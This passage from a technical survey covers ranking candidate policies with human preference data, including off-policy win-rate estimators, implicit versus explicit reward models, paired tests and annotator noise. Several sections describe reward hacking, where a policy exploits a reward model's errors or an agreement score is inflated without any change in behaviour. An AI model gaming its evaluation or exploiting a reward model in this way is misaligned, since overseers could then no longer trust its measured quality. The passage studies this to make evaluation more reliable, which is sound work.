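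This experiment used scores instead of preference pairs. Bhargava and colleagues' weights are unlikely to work better on pairs, because each weight is the product of two responses' ratios.

Another weakness of logs from real use is that users often choose the model themselves. Someone who likes concise answers may pick a concise model and also rate it higher than others would, so two models' ratings come from different kinds of people. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small experiment with randomly assigned models, together with new outputs from each model on stored prompts, is enough to determine how the models compare. The log can make the estimate more precise but can't replace the experiment. Their proof covers single answers, not conversations in which the user's reactions shape what the model writes next.

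*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) deals with a new model that no person has judged. Language models judge its answers against those of older models, and human comparisons of the older models help correct the judges' biases, such as a preference for longer answers. This method, too, needs new outputs and a fitted model of the judges.

### Estimating a win rate over the reference policy

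Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate a real win rate from old pairs, with the reference policy as the opponent. They assume that the reference policy produced both responses in each pair independently. One response can then stand in for the evaluated policy, with a weight, and the other for the opponent. Since either can play either part, their weighted estimator uses each pair twice and simplifies to

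$$\hat p_{\text{IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}$$

This is half the average probability ratio of the preferred responses, and calculating it doesn't require a reward model. Suppose P is the reference policy in the three-response example, people always prefer A to B and B to C, and identical responses count as half a win. The result is then 23% for Q and 59% for R, which are their exact win rates over P.

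The doubly robust version adds a fitted function $\hat g(x, y, y')$ for the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. Write $w_i^1$ and $w_i^2$ for the probability ratios of the two responses and $z_i$ for the label, which is 1 if people preferred the first. The estimate is then

$$\hat p_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\tfrac12 \sum_{a=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\hat g(x_i, y, y_i^a) + \tfrac12\,(w_i^1 - w_i^2)\big(z_i - \hat g(x_i, y_i^1, y_i^2)\big)\Big]$$

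The first part is the direct method and requires new samples from the policy. The function $\hat g$ can come from a Bradley-Terry reward model or from a more general preference model, so the estimate again depends on a fitted model of human judgement.

Setting $\hat g$ to one half everywhere amounts to having no model, and leaves

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{4n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(w_i^+ - w_i^-\big)$$

where $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ are the ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. (Xu, Ye and colleagues write that setting $\hat g$ to zero recovers the weighted estimator, but in the printed formula this makes the result too low by one half on average.) So there is an agreement score that equals a win rate on average. It compares the same ratios as DPO's implicit reward, but without taking logarithms.

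The logarithm matters a lot in practice. In the coffee-stain example, the ratios are about 403 and 2.7, so that pair alone would add 100 to an average that must be between 0 and 1. The theory requires a fixed upper limit on the ratios. Xu, Ye and colleagues cut off large ratios in training, but they acknowledge that the variance may still be a problem when the policies differ substantially.

The doubly robust estimate provably approaches the true win rate as the data grows if either $\hat g$ or the reference policy's probabilities are correct. If both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors. In an experiment, a small language model wrote film reviews, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of them, and the estimate was computed for a DPO-trained version of the model whose true win rate was 68.1%. Replacing either $\hat g$ with random numbers or the reference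 policy with an untuned model still gave a small error once there was enough data. With both replaced, the error was much larger and hardly shrank beyond 800 pairs. The experiment supports the theory for one policy fairly close to its reference, but doesn't test whether the estimator can rank several policies.

The ratio has an upper limit in best-of-$N$ sampling, where a model writes $N$ responses and a scoring function picks the best. If a response scores higher than a share $u$ of the model's usual responses and no two responses tie, the ratio is approximately $N u^{N-1}$, which can't exceed $N$. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation to evaluate such policies without knowing any response's probability. It also extends the method to win rates from logged preference pairs, but the extension also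 uses a fitted preference model.

Even these weights quickly shrink the effective sample. On school mathematics problems, where correct answers replaced preferences, it fell from 3,973 prompts at $N = 1$ to about 25 at $N = 256$. For one model, every $N$ above 1 made the answers worse, but choosing the $N$ with the highest doubly robust estimate picked a harmful value in 73% of repetitions. Choosing the $N$ whose confidence interval for the improvement had the highest lower end, and keeping $N = 1$ if no lower end was above zero, reduced this to 14%.

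### Long sequences of actions

In control tasks, the probability ratios multiply over the steps of a segment. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the logging policy to take each recorded action, the product after 100 steps is about 14,000. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid such products, but they use a reward model, which they fit to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. Then they work backwards from the last step, training a network at each step to predict the reward still to come if the evaluated policy takes over. This procedure, called fitted Q-evaluation, uses transitions recorded under another policy.

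They prove how fast the error shrinks with more data. For a task of $H$ steps, with $K$ recorded transitions and $M$ comparisons per step, the average error in a policy's value is, apart from constants, logarithms and one smaller term, at most

$$H\kappa_1 K^{-\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha + d}} + H(\kappa_1 + \kappa_2)\, M^{-\frac{\alpha_r}{2\alpha_r + 2d_r}}$$

The exponents depend on how smooth the functions are ($\alpha$ for the values, $\alpha_r$ for the reward) and on how many dimensions matter ($d$ and $d_r$). If $\alpha_r$ and $d_r$ are both 2, the second exponent is −1/4, so halving the error from the preferences takes 16 times as many comparisons. When the reward is much simpler than the task, fairly few comparisons suffice, and Li and colleagues conclude that evaluation from preferences can be as efficient as from observed rewards.

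Coverage matters again through $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, which measure how far the situations the evaluated policy would reach differ from those in the transitions and the comparisons, respectively. A robot that often spills coffee will have a large $\kappa_2$ if no viewer ever judged a spill. Fortunately, the two mismatches add up instead of multiplying.

The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that judges compare single actions in particular states, not whole segments, and that they choose according to immediate reward, not regret. Judges also need a third option with a known reward of zero, because comparisons alone don't determine the level of the rewards. The theorem limits the error of one value at a time, so it guarantees the order of two policies only if their values differ by more than the two errors combined. Li and colleagues report no experiments.

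## What does a separate reward model add, and what does it cost?

Existing judgements can't show how people would rate responses that aren't in the data. Most remedies involve fitting a model of human judgement, usually a reward model. A reward model can score any output, including ones nobody has judged, but the score may be wrong, and a policy can look good because of the error.

### The two evaluations side by side

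| | Agreement score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must learn from the pairs | Nothing | A reward function |
| What the policy must do | Supply actions or probabilities for recorded items | Act, or write new responses |
| Outputs outside the data | Ignored | Judged by extrapolation |
| Assumptions about people | None for counting pairs, a choice model for interpreting logistic scores | Usually one hidden value per output |
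| How to game it | Reorder the recorded items | Produce outputs that the reward model overrates |

An agreement score works with little data. A count of correct pairs over 200 labels has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, whereas a reward model fitted to that many labels may be useless. But the standard error only applies to pairs like the recorded ones. In the three-response example, suppose a reward model trained on comparisons of A with B gives A a reward of 1.39 and B a reward of 0. Its reward for C depends on how the network generalises. If C gets −2.20, policy Q, which answers C 70% of the time, has the lowest average reward of the three policies. If C gets anything above 0.92, Q has the highest. Average reward therefore depends heavily on a value for C that hasn't been checked against any comparison, while the agreement score doesn't depend on C at all.

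Counting pairs requires no theory of how people choose, but contradictory preferences are still a problem. When preferences run in a circle, as with the slow, medium and fast robots, neither a policy's probabilities nor a reward model can match more than two of the three choices.

Raw ranking accuracy and average reward can be gamed in different ways. A developer can raise a language model's ranking accuracy without visibly changing its behaviour. In the coffee-stain example, multiplying the preferred answer's probability by 1,000 puts it ahead of the other answer, yet the model would still write it less than once in a billion billion attempts. This does not raise average reward, which depends only on what the policy produces. To inflate average reward, a policy has to produce outputs that the reward model overrates, and training against the reward model is in effect a search for such outputs.

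### Average reward and the odds of winning

Average reward has a simple relation to win rate if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds that they prefer a response $y$ to an opponent's response $y_0$ are then the difference between the two rewards:

$$\log \frac{P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)} = r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)$$

Averaging over prompts, the policy's responses and the responses of an opponent $q$ gives

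$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\Big] = J(\pi) - J(q)$$

where $J$ is average reward. The opponent's term is the same for every candidate, so average reward ranks policies in the same order as their average log-odds of winning, whoever the opponent is. This makes it one of the evaluations that Zhang and Ranganath's theorem allows.

In the three-response example, winning 80%, 50% and 10% of the time corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, 0 and −2.20. If these are the rewards, P averages 0.33, Q −1.26 and R 0.61, which ranks them in the same order as their win rates of 58%, 28% and 64%.

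The two orders can also differ because log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to its log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. An evaluator who wants the win rate can sample the opponent's responses too and apply the logistic function to each reward difference before averaging.

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't fix the level of the rewards. As *From Approximation to Emergence* puts it, they identify rewards only up to shifts that depend on the prompt. If $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$, every predicted preference stays the same, and

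$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_x[c(x)]$$

The added term $c(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't change the ranking if all policies answer the same prompts, but it can if they answer different ones. If $c(x)$ is 5 for mathematics questions and 0 for poems, a policy tested on 60% mathematics gains one point over a policy tested on 40%, regardless of the quality of their answers. For the same reason, a higher average reward on mathematics than on poetry doesn't show that a model is better at mathematics.

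In control tasks, adding a constant to the total reward for a run is harmless, but adding a positive constant to every step favours longer runs. The coffee robot's best policy could then be never to reach the table.

### Is a probability-based score a hidden reward model?

One objection to agreement scores for language models is that they only hide the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that DPO still involves reward modelling, because the log-ratio to the reference policy acts as an implicit reward. The same applies to other policies, since any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) adds that if an explicit reward produced the policy, the implicit reward equals that explicit reward up to a constant for each prompt.

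The objection is partly right. The logistic score with log-ratios is the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood of the recorded pairs under the policy's implicit reward, and developers compute the same quantity when they test an ordinary reward model.

But in an agreement score, each candidate supplies its own reward. The score compares two candidates as judges of the same recorded responses. A separate reward model is a single judge that compares what the candidates produce. The difference becomes obvious if one tries to grade a policy's own outputs by its own implicit reward. The average is

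$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

which is never negative and grows as the policy moves away from its reference, in any direction. With P as the reference and $\beta = 1$, Q would get 1.06, R 0.09 and P itself 0, although Q has by far the lowest win rate.

The implicit reward of one fixed model can grade new outputs, but then it serves as an ordinary reward model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They sampled several responses per prompt from a DPO-trained model and labelled those with the highest and lowest implicit reward as preferred and rejected. They then trained the model again on these pairs, mixed with some GPT-4-labelled pairs from UltraFeedback, its original preference data. With a correction for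 length, the method raised length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by 8.0 percentage points for a model based on Zephyr and 9.4 for one based on Llama 3.

The length correction mattered because the implicit reward strongly favoured long answers. The responses it chose were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected, while UltraFeedback showed almost no such difference. Subtracting 0.023 from the reward per character brought the average difference to −21 characters. An implicit reward can therefore be exploited too, and correcting one bias may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that such corrections redirect optimisation pressure elsewhere.

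The objection fits distance scores less well. A policy's negative distance to a segment also gives that segment a number. For a deterministic policy, this number equals the log-probability, up to scale and a constant, under a version of the policy with suitable noise around its actions. But the policy being evaluated has no such noise, and its real log-probabilities would be useless for scoring because it gives every action other than its own a probability of zero.

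Even this reading fails for random policies. The robot that picks the actions (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with equal probability has an average distance of 0.5 from each of them, and also from (0.3, 0.4), which it never takes. If negative distance were the reward, all three actions would earn the same amount, and the robot's behaviour would not be the optimum that an implicit reward guarantees. A distance score therefore provides a rule for comparing segments, but not in general a reward that explains the policy.

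### Explicit and implicit rewards on new data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared a policy's implicit reward, used as a judge, with a separate reward model, often called an explicit one. They trained both kinds on one preference dataset at a time, from the same starting models: two Gemma models and a Mistral model, ranging from 2 to 7 billion parameters. They then tested them on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from other sources.

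On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit reward model and the implicit rewards were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On data from elsewhere, it was ahead in more than 90%, but the differences were modest. Across five shifted settings, the accuracy of implicit rewards dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. They also did worse when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the source of the responses changed.

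Lin and colleagues then used each kind of reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on the smaller Gemma model. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards and to 11.1% with implicit ones. In this test, at least, the explicit rewards' small advantage in accuracy came with a better policy.

Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. The two kinds can share the same network, data and loss. An explicit model adds one layer, a vector $u$, and computes the reward from the hidden state $h$ after the complete response:

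$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

Suppose training changes only $u$ and leaves the hidden states fixed. A small update on one pair then changes the reward of any other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\bar x, \bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle$$

A model trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" will also prefer "Sure" to "Never" if the hidden states for the two pairs differ in a similar direction. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so the preference often extends to new wording.

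The corresponding assumption for the implicit reward is that training changes only the tokens' own vectors. With one-token responses, an update on "Yes" over "No" changes only the vectors of those two tokens. The log-ratio between "Sure" and "Never" depends only on their vectors and the prompt, so it doesn't change. The implicit reward therefore scores the two tokens in every unseen pair equally, which gives it 50% accuracy on those pairs, however good the hidden states are. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove this. They also prove that the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that the widest-margin separator of the training pairs ranks correctly.

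With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than produce a tie, because training on a preferred response can lower the reward of a paraphrase. The change in a new response's reward depends on every pairing of its tokens with tokens in the recorded responses, and pairs of different tokens in similar contexts can contribute negatively.

An experiment with four small language models produced this effect. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses expressed agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit rewards were about 2% accurate, far below chance.

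On ordinary preference data, the gap was smaller and sometimes reversed. The table gives percentage accuracies averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
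| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit reward models handle new wording better than implicit ones, as the theory predicts. But implicit rewards trained on chat were ten points more accurate on mathematics and code, and Razin, Lin and colleagues leave the reason open. The first row of their results also disagrees with Lin and colleagues, who found almost no gap between the two kinds on held-out pairs. The evidence supports a claim about changes in wording, but not a general ranking of the two kinds. Neither study includes a distance score.

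The same research rules out the popular explanation that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. A policy can separate correct from incorrect responses by a reward margin of $\delta$ without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a policy that starts with a $10^{-20}$ probability of producing a correct response would still almost never produce one.

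Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate at distinguishing valid cycles from invalid ones, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. Scoring the policy by the accuracy of its implicit reward would have given it a nearly perfect score, even though the policy never generated a valid cycle.

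Results on RMGAP, Zhou and Li's benchmark of May 2026, show how much the choice of models affects comparisons between explicit and implicit rewards. Tulu 3's implicit reward was 55.4% accurate, while the best explicit model of similar size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was 70.0% accurate. The two models have different base models and training data, so the 14.6-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a separate reward model. Tulu 3's own explicit model leads its implicit reward by only half as much. Another explicit model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 50.0%, no better than guessing.

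Picking the best of four responses was harder. Tulu's implicit reward was right 31% of the time, its explicit reward model 39% and the Skywork model 49%, compared with 25% for chance. An evaluator who averages rewards over a policy's outputs therefore relies on rewards that can be wrong in half of such cases. Zhou and Li also caution that they haven't checked whether a high score leads to a better policy, and that language models wrote both the prompts and the responses.

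### When a better fit doesn't give a better policy

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (September 2026), Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of choosing which clips to ask about when the number of questions is limited. Each method got 60 questions on each of 12 simulated control tasks, and a program answered them using the true rewards. The resulting reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted held-out preferences. But policies trained on them with IQL performed about equally well, on average as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true rewards.

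The scale of the rewards may explain part of this. If two rewards differ by 2, halving every reward lowers the predicted preference from 88% to 73%, which can change the fit a great deal. But halving doesn't change the order of policies by average reward, and Zhou and Biyik rescaled the rewards before training anyway. The recordings may also explain part of it, because offline reinforcement learning on expert demonstrations can largely ignore the reward and imitate. Zhou and Biyik therefore also trained policies with every reward set to zero. On most tasks these policies set a lower limit, so the rewards did have some influence. Still, similar returns after training don't show that the reward models would rank a fixed set of policies equally well.

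Reward models with similar accuracy can also produce very different language-model policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two models that write out their judgments of responses and had comparable accuracy on three standard benchmarks. It used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. The other policy's performance collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. Ranking that policy's checkpoints by training reward would have favored the later, damaged ones.

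Exploitation of this kind doesn't occur in every run. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked one run of DPO and one of reinforcement learning with a reward model on HH-RLHF, the dataset of assistant responses. Under DPO, accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising while the win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, average reward and win rate rose together throughout. Average reward was therefore a better guide to win rate than held-out accuracy was, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because each measure was applied only to the policy trained by its own method. A stricter test would apply both measures to the same checkpoints. Before its win rate fell, DPO also had higher win rates than reinforcement learning at a comparable KL divergence, which He and colleagues see as a benefit of learning directly from human preferences.

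Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to what it does in training. In the simplest case they study, where training on one output doesn't directly affect the logits of the others, each output's logit grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J(\pi)\big)$$

Suppose a policy gives a good answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time, and a bad one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.5, and 0. The average reward is 0.26, and the mediocre answer's logit grows 16 times as fast as the good one's because the policy gives it much more often. Training may then stall around mediocre answers. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer 0, only the good answer gains. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors can speed up improvement. Other errors hardly matter, such as those on outputs the starting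 policy almost never gives.

Neither result applies to ranking finished policies. Under the faulty reward, a policy that always gives the mediocre answer scores the same as one that always gives the bad answer. Also, an output that one policy almost never gives may be another policy's usual answer. A less accurate reward model can therefore be better for training than a more accurate one but worse for evaluation.

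### How researchers evaluate reward models

The standard test of a reward model is ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, which treats all errors as equally bad. Shang and colleagues weight errors by how much harm they are expected to do in training. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, their measures usually tracked the quality of the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well its scores predict the resulting quality when a reward model is used to choose the best of several responses or to train with PPO. It reports a much higher correlation than other benchmarks achieve.

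Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that the policy a reward model produces can be a misleading measure of the model's quality. Unstable training can make a good reward model look bad, and a policy may succeed more because of the algorithm than the reward. They instead test whether a reward model ranks existing policies correctly, which is also its job in policy evaluation.

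Their method needs only pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories. It first trains a policy to imitate the rejected ones. From the preferred ones it estimates $Q^E(s,a)$, the value of taking an action and then acting like the expert who produced them. It then improves the policy in small steps, each of which reweights the actions:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(Q^E(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

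If the estimates are exact, each step produces a better policy, so the correct ranking of the policies is known without a true reward. The reward model being tested then scores runs of each policy, and its grade is the rank correlation between the ranking from its scores and the known ranking.

Wang and colleagues tried this on HalfCheetah and on a grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. They compared it with TAC, an earlier measure based on agreement with the trajectory comparisons.

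| Reward under test | TAC, both tasks | New measure, grid world | New measure, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward plus a small bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| True reward plus a large bonus for another goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

A reward function that gives a high value to the wrong goal can agree with every recorded comparison and still rank policies in the wrong order. Checking a reward model against preference pairs therefore has the same limitation as checking a policy against them.

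The constant reward probably gets a strongly negative grade in the grid world because the runs differ in length. A positive constant adds reward at every step, so policies that reach the goal sooner collect less. Wang and colleagues state that adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its grade, but with their formula for finite runs, this is true only if all runs are equally long.

The method assumes that a single expert, optimal under the true reward, produced all the preferred trajectories. Real preference data rarely meet this condition, because the better of two clips may still be poor. With few comparisons, the estimate of $Q^E$ may also be too inaccurate to guarantee that each policy improves on the last. A high grade covers only behaviour between the rejected and the preferred trajectories, so a candidate outside that range could still exploit the reward model.

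## How should someone rank candidate policies with these scores?

Suppose a developer has trained several versions of a chatbot or robot controller and can afford to test only a few of them with people. An agreement score can help choose which ones, in six steps:

1. Set aside preference pairs that no candidate trained on.
2. Find out which policies produced the items in those pairs.
3. Choose a score that suits the available information.
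4. Compute it for every candidate on every pair, and keep the individual results.
5. Compare the candidates on the same pairs.
6. Collect new judgements of the leading candidates' own outputs.

### Preparing the pairs and choosing a score

A policy can memorise the labels of its training pairs, so its agreement with them is a poor guide to how it ranks new ones. Holding out whole prompts is safest. UltraFeedback, for example, has four responses per prompt, which make six pairs, and training on five of them reveals much about the label of the sixth. Pairs also don't count as held out if a developer used them to pick a checkpoint or to fit a reward model that then trained a candidate.

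The second step shows how closely the pairs resemble what the candidates would produce. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains over 40,000 human comparisons of responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. A model from late 2026 may write quite differently. A candidate descended from one of those 17 models may also give that model's responses a high probability regardless of quality, so it's worth repeating the comparison without the pairs that include them.

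| What the evaluator has | Suitable score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The candidates' actions in recorded states | Action distance | The units affect the order |
| The candidates' probabilities | Ranking accuracy, raw and length-normalised | Length affects the order |
| A reference policy as well | Implicit-reward accuracy | It measures change, not current behaviour |
| The logging policy's probabilities as well | Reweighted estimate | A few pairs carry most of the weight |

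Implicit-reward accuracies are hard to compare if the candidates started from different reference policies, because each measures progress from its own reference. Scores normalised by token count are also hard to compare, because two language models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Dividing by words or characters treats the models more equally. If a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities its model assigns to given texts, the evaluator has to go straight to the sixth step.

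Zhang and Jiang (2021) point out in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that developers use evaluation methods to choose training settings, but many of these methods have settings of their own, which makes the problem circular. Agreement scores with an $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $\lambda$ have this problem too, and changing $\alpha$ can reverse a ranking. An evaluator should set these values before looking at the results, or report the ranking for several values.

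### Sampling error and paired tests

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If a candidate ranks 600 of 1,000 independent pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.0155$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3 percentage points, so the accuracy on the larger set is probably between 57% and 63%.

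Now suppose candidate A gets 63% and candidate B 60% on the same 1,000 pairs, with these individual results:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 560 | 70 |
| A wrong | 40 | 330 |

If we treat the two accuracies as separate measurements, the difference of 3 points has a margin of 4.3 points, and B might be the better one. A paired test uses the difference on each pair instead. The candidates get the same result on 890 pairs, so only the other 110 add noise. The standard error of the difference is

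$$\sqrt{\frac{0.11 - 0.03^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0104$$

which gives a margin of 2 points. A is therefore probably ahead by between 1 and 5 points.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To detect a true difference $\delta$ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, one needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

pairs, where $v$ is the variance of the difference on a single pair. In this example that is about 950 pairs for a paired test, compared with 4,100 pairs for each candidate in an unpaired one.

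These formulas assume the pairs are independent, but pairs often share a prompt, an annotator or, in control tasks, a recording. For one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Haldar and colleagues' test set had ten pairs for each of 369 prompts. If a candidate got all ten pairs right or all ten wrong for each prompt, the 3,690 pairs would carry no more information than 369, and the standard error at 70% accuracy would be 2.4 points instead of 0.75.

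*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons. Evaluations often don't account for pairing or clustering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing (2026) as finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

The more candidates there are, the more the top score tends to overstate true accuracy. If 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 60% and their scoring errors are independent, the best of them will score about 63% on average over 1,000 pairs. The effect is smaller when all candidates are scored on the same pairs, because their errors then tend to go in the same direction. Scoring the leaders again on a second held-out set gives estimates free of this bias.

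### Random errors in the labels

Suppose that each pair has one correct label, but that annotators choose the wrong one with probability $\eta$, regardless of the pair. A candidate with true accuracy $a$ then has an observed accuracy of

$$a_{\text{obs}} = (1-\eta)\,a + \eta\,(1-a) = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,a$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, true accuracies of 80% and 70% appear as 65% and 60%. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. The number of pairs needed to detect a gap is roughly inversely proportional to its square, so half the gap takes about four times as many pairs. If the two candidates choose differently on a fifth of the pairs, a paired test needs about 150 pairs with perfect labels and 620 with the noisy ones.

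The noise also sets a ceiling. A perfect candidate would score only 75% here, so 65% is better than it looks.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives the same formula for classifiers with any number of classes. It also proves that the model that scores highest on noisy labels is guaranteed to be the best one, for every set of models and every dataset, if and only if the label errors are uniformly random and rare enough to leave the correct label the most likely one.

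### Errors that favour long responses

In the next example, annotators get 20% of the labels wrong. The better response is the longer one in half of the pairs and the shorter one in the other half. Candidate C is equally accurate on both halves, while candidate D tends to favour long responses.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy when the better response is longer | 75% | 95% |
| True accuracy when the better response is shorter | 75% | 45% |
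| True accuracy overall | 75% | 70% |
| Observed accuracy, errors at random | 65% | 62% |
| Observed accuracy, all errors in favour of the longer response | 65% | 72% |

In the last row, the annotators are always right when the better response is longer and wrong 40% of the time when it is shorter. D now leads by 7 points because it makes the same mistakes as the annotators, and collecting more pairs would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

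Systematic errors don't always do this much damage. In one of Toner and Storkey's tests, with a noise rate of 42%, the decision tree that scored highest on the noisy labels was 18% less accurate on the true labels than the best tree. But when they used noisy labels to decide when to stop training neural networks, the results matched or beat those with clean labels, within the uncertainty, in 93% of settings, most of which involved systematic errors. They don't fully understand why this worked so well, and their tests used image datasets, not preferences.

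Votes alone can't establish whether a preference for length is an error. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a number $\theta_k$ to the Bradley-Terry model for how much annotator $k$ favours a given attribute, such as length. The paper proves that the votes determine how the annotators' biases differ, provided enough annotators judged the same pairs, but not the average bias. If everyone favours long responses equally, the votes look exactly as they would if long responses were better, so the evaluator has to decide how much length should count.

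They also signed each response with a name and simulated annotators who favoured some names over others. DPO training raised a policy's probability of using a favoured name from 0.5 to 0.96. That change would improve the policy's position in a ranking based on held-out labels from the same annotators.

The size of the length bias varies. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that people systematically prefer longer clinical answers, even when these aren't safer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest bias, too weak to separate preferred from rejected responses alone. Collecting data more carefully may not remove the bias. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public chatbot comparison site, notes that many such effects reflect ordinary human judgement and that a model's response speed may also influence votes.

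### How often annotators agree

If two annotators make random errors independently at the rate $\eta$, they agree on a share of pairs

$$A = (1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2$$

It follows that $(1-2\eta)^2 = 2A - 1$, so an evaluator needs roughly $1/(2A-1)$ times as many pairs as with perfect labels.

| Agreement between two annotators | Implied error rate | Pairs needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
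| 80% | 11% | 1.7 times |
| 68% | 20% | 2.8 times |
| 62.5% | 25% | 4 times |

Annotator agreement varies across recent datasets. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students agreed on close to 80% of 300 Chinese samples, which the paper compares with a range of 60% to 75%. In *SocialArena* (2026), all three annotators chose the same one of four labels on 39% of samples, compared with the 6% expected from random answers. People also don't always repeat their own choices. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response 68% of the time.

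For other datasets, researchers report weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated it from all the individual annotations in two datasets and got 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but only after keeping the three annotations per sample that agreed most and dropping samples where even those differed widely. Such steps can raise kappa considerably. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control and filtering.

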